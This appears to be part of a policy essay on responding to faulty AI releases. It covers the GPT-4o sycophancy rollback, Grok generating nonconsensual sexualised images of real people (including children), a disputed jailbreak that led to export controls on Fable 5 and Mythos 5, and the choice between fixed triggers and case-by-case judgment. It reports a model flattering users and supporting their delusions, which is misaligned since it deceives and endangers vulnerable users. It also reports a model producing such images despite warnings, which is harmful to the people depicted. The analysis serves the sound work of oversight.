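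A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault. If a new jailbreak works on both versions, going back to the old one achieves little.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions.

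By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. So most users had the faulty version for three or four days.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

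Before launch, OpenAI had put the update through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of test questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | No failure that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests that could affect the launch measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the good results and went ahead with the launch despite the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

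The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because people often enjoy hearing that they are right. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training, which had probably helped cause the problem. A longer trial might have done better, since users can tire of flattery after a few weeks, but only if OpenAI had also asked them something other than which answer they preferred.

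OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits, even when it cannot measure them precisely and the user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the process and planned an optional early phase in which volunteers could comment on some models. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected users to notice little difference, but it said it would announce even subtle updates in future.

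These changes address the fault OpenAI found, but they don't rule out the same mistake. The company did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, before it holds a model back, so a manager facing a deadline could again decide that testers' impressions are too vague to outweigh good metrics.

OpenAI also concluded that it had missed a change in how people used ChatGPT. It said they were asking for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Excessive praise is more dangerous in such conversations, because a model that praises a plan to stop taking medication could get someone killed. Meta's conditions for a new report would not have covered this case, because the update did not pose a catastrophic risk and could cause harm without making the model more capable.

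### Grok and pictures of real people

In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image generator to Grok, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. On 29 December, his social network X began letting users ask Grok to alter photographs of real people. Many used it to undress women in pictures, and some used it to undress children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in 11 days, including over 23,000 of children. It sorted a random sample of 20,000 images, found 101 sexualised images of children, and scaled the results up. It counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so the figures include images that would be legal in many countries. But whether an altered photograph is legal matters little to a woman whose colleagues are passing it round. The number of images is large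 even if the estimate is too high by half.

xAI narrowed the feature in two steps. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. The company's aim was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, and people may well behave better when their name is on a card payment. But this reduced the number of people who could make the images without stopping anyone who paid.

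Governments had begun to act by then. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes further limits that X announced that same day. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, but did not name those places.

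The limits reduced what the public saw more than they reduced what Grok would do. Euronews (2026) reported a week later that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, could still get sexualised images of individuals. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed. They told Grok that the person had not agreed, and often that the person was vulnerable.

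| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child, and it still produced more images of him. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts.

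With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the tests don't cover the most explicit images. The comparison with the other three chatbots is stronger evidence. Rivals could refuse these requests in January 2026, so xAI could have made its chatbot refuse them too.

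Ofcom welcomed the limits but kept investigating, while Malaysia and the Philippines responded by lifting their blocks. The European Commission was more cautious and opened an investigation of X on 26 January. That investigation was still unfinished on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

That law requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentions Grok as a risk. One describes child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If so, the law already had a suitable trigger for an assessment, but it failed because X itself decided what counted as part of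 its service. A regulator could close this gap by listing integrated AI systems as features that always need an assessment.

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make such material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers realistic images that show, without explicit consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). It separately bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Developers that serve Europe now have to check every image tool against this ban, even if the tool has not changed. But many of the bikini pictures in the Reuters test may fall outside it, because they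 showed no intimate parts. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new rules as much as it needed to enforce the old ones.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, and the law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

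| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and both models go offline |
| 26 June | The department lets a small group of American cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is back on sale worldwide |

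The government's stated reason concerned users more than the model's conduct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order was based on the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

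Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique very differently, as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that if regulators withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release any.

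Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry thought the action had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government may have had secret intelligence about foreign plans to use the models, which these critics could not have seen, but such intelligence would not make the jailbreak more powerful.

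The order was also poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works for Americans as well as foreigners, so a ban by nationality would have left American criminals with access while shutting out foreign hospitals and software maintainers. The ban made more sense as a way to prevent diversion to foreign armies, but Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners, so it withdrew access for everyone.

Lawyers also questioned the government's authority. Export controls normally restrict transfers of sensitive technology, such as the sale of advanced chips abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of these laws because it covered people who only use a model on the developer's computers. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge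 of export controls, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review.

### Back online in steps

Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, returned first. The Next Web (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which found "significant progress" and allowed access for "certain trusted partners" but did not mention Fable 5. This order makes more sense if the worry was who might be using the model than if it was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic knew Mythos 5's customers by name but did not know everyone with a Fable 5 account.

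The department withdrew all the controls four days later. According to a letter described by DW, Anthropic had agreed to actively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Nobody published criteria for judging whether either had happened, so Anthropic's customers regained access to the model without knowing what might lead the department to restrict it again.

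The two sides had disagreed largely about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for measuring it. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The draft defines a "universal" jailbreak and covers how developers should respond to different kinds. Anthropic presents it as a starting point for discussion and has invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks they find in Fable 5. With such a scale, officials and the company could have used evidence in June to decide where Amazon's finding belonged on it. They would still have had to agree on how severe a jailbreak must be before a model is taken off the market.

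### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to a "small group of trusted partners" that the Trump administration had approved. ABC News reported that there were roughly 20 of these customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross its risk threshold. But it gave as one reason for the phased release that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. OpenAI also said that government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default", and it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

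OpenAI thus held back a model that it had judged safe enough under its own framework. It had presumably planned the launch around that judgment, but at the government's request it limited the model to a much smaller group of users than planned.

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June that set up a framework for such requests. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation is voluntary, the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and officials were still developing the framework when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Fable 5 went offline because the Commerce Department used export law against models already on sale, not because of this order, which concerns models before release.

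In practice the two are hard to distinguish. A company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's best product has a strong reason to agree when officials ask it to wait. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as de facto licensing. That description seems right about the pressure on developers, but a licensing law would normally also specify what they must show, how long the decision may take and how they can appeal.

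As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check which models officials have examined, or by what standard. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Congress had not passed such a law by the start of December.

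### Triggers fixed in advance or judgment in each case

A fixed trigger is a rule, written before launch, that the developer will respond in a certain way if a certain event happens. For example, a developer might promise to suspend an agent's internet access within a day if the agent attacks an outside system.

The GPT-4o case supports fixed triggers. OpenAI's staff had to weigh a few colleagues' unease against good test results when the update was ready to launch, which is when people least want to hear about a problem. If the company had decided months earlier that such doubts would delay any launch by a week, nobody would have had to argue for a delay. The Fable 5 case supports them for a different reason. With a published standard, Anthropic would have known what to fix, its customers would have known what to expect, and officials would have found it harder to treat one company more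 harshly than another.

But companies can write triggers only for events they can imagine. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could stop a launch, so a trigger based on its test results would not have stopped the update. Companies can also draft a trigger so loosely that it hardly binds them. Meta promises to update a report after a "material" change, but Meta decides which changes are material.

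The right level is hard to choose when events are rare. Suppose the developer of Larch normally learns of one serious incident a month, and the incidents are unrelated. The table shows how the two triggers would work.

| Trigger | False alarms if nothing has changed | Average wait if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in a month | About one a year | Just under two months |
| Five incidents in a month | About one every 23 years | Five to six months |

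The lower trigger would lead the developer to restrict a product that didn't need restricting about once a year, while the higher one could leave a model that had become three times as dangerous on the market for half a year. More data would help, but for the worst harms, that data would exist only if the harms had occurred.

The choice becomes easier if the trigger starts a review instead of a withdrawal. A false alarm then takes a few days of staff time, so the developer can choose the lower level. For the most serious triggers, it could add a temporary and reversible restriction, such as turning off one tool, and set a date by which named people must decide what to do next and publish their reasons. The rule would make the review mandatory, but they would still need judgment to choose between narrowing, rolling back and withdrawing the release, because the right response depends on details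 that no rule written in advance could include.

Governments need fixed rules more than developers do. A developer that misjudges a case loses customers to its competitors, but customers have no alternative to the Commerce Department. Governments may still need an emergency power to act on secret evidence, since publishing the evidence could help an attacker. That power would be easier to defend if any restriction imposed under it lapsed after, say, two weeks unless a court or an independent panel had seen the evidence and agreed.

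### People who depend on the model

Any of these responses can hurt people who rely on a model. When Fable 5 became unavailable on a Friday evening, Anthropic's other models kept working, so a firm that had built a product on Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 and accept worse results. Defenders using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost more, because no public model could replace it and attackers could keep working during the two-week interruption.

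Some people depend on a model's manner more than its abilities. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days, after many people complained. Some had grown attached to the older model and described losing it as a bereavement. GPT-5 did better on the usual tests, so a developer that looked only at those scores would have expected few complaints.

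When users depend on a model, the developer has good reason to give them notice, as Character.AI did with its teenage users, to keep the previous version available for a while, and to narrow a release before withdrawing it. But when a model is helping criminals or encouraging a user's delusions, a notice period also prolongs the harm, and the developer may have to act at once. It can still tell users what has happened, let them export their conversations, and refer those who seem distressed to someone who can help.

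Users' dependence on a harmful model is a much weaker reason to keep it running, because dependence grows the longer the model is available. If OpenAI had left the flattering version of GPT-4o in place for a year, far more people would have been upset to lose it, including many of those it was harming most. A developer that reviews a release in its first weeks can reverse its decision before many people rely on the model at work or in their personal lives.
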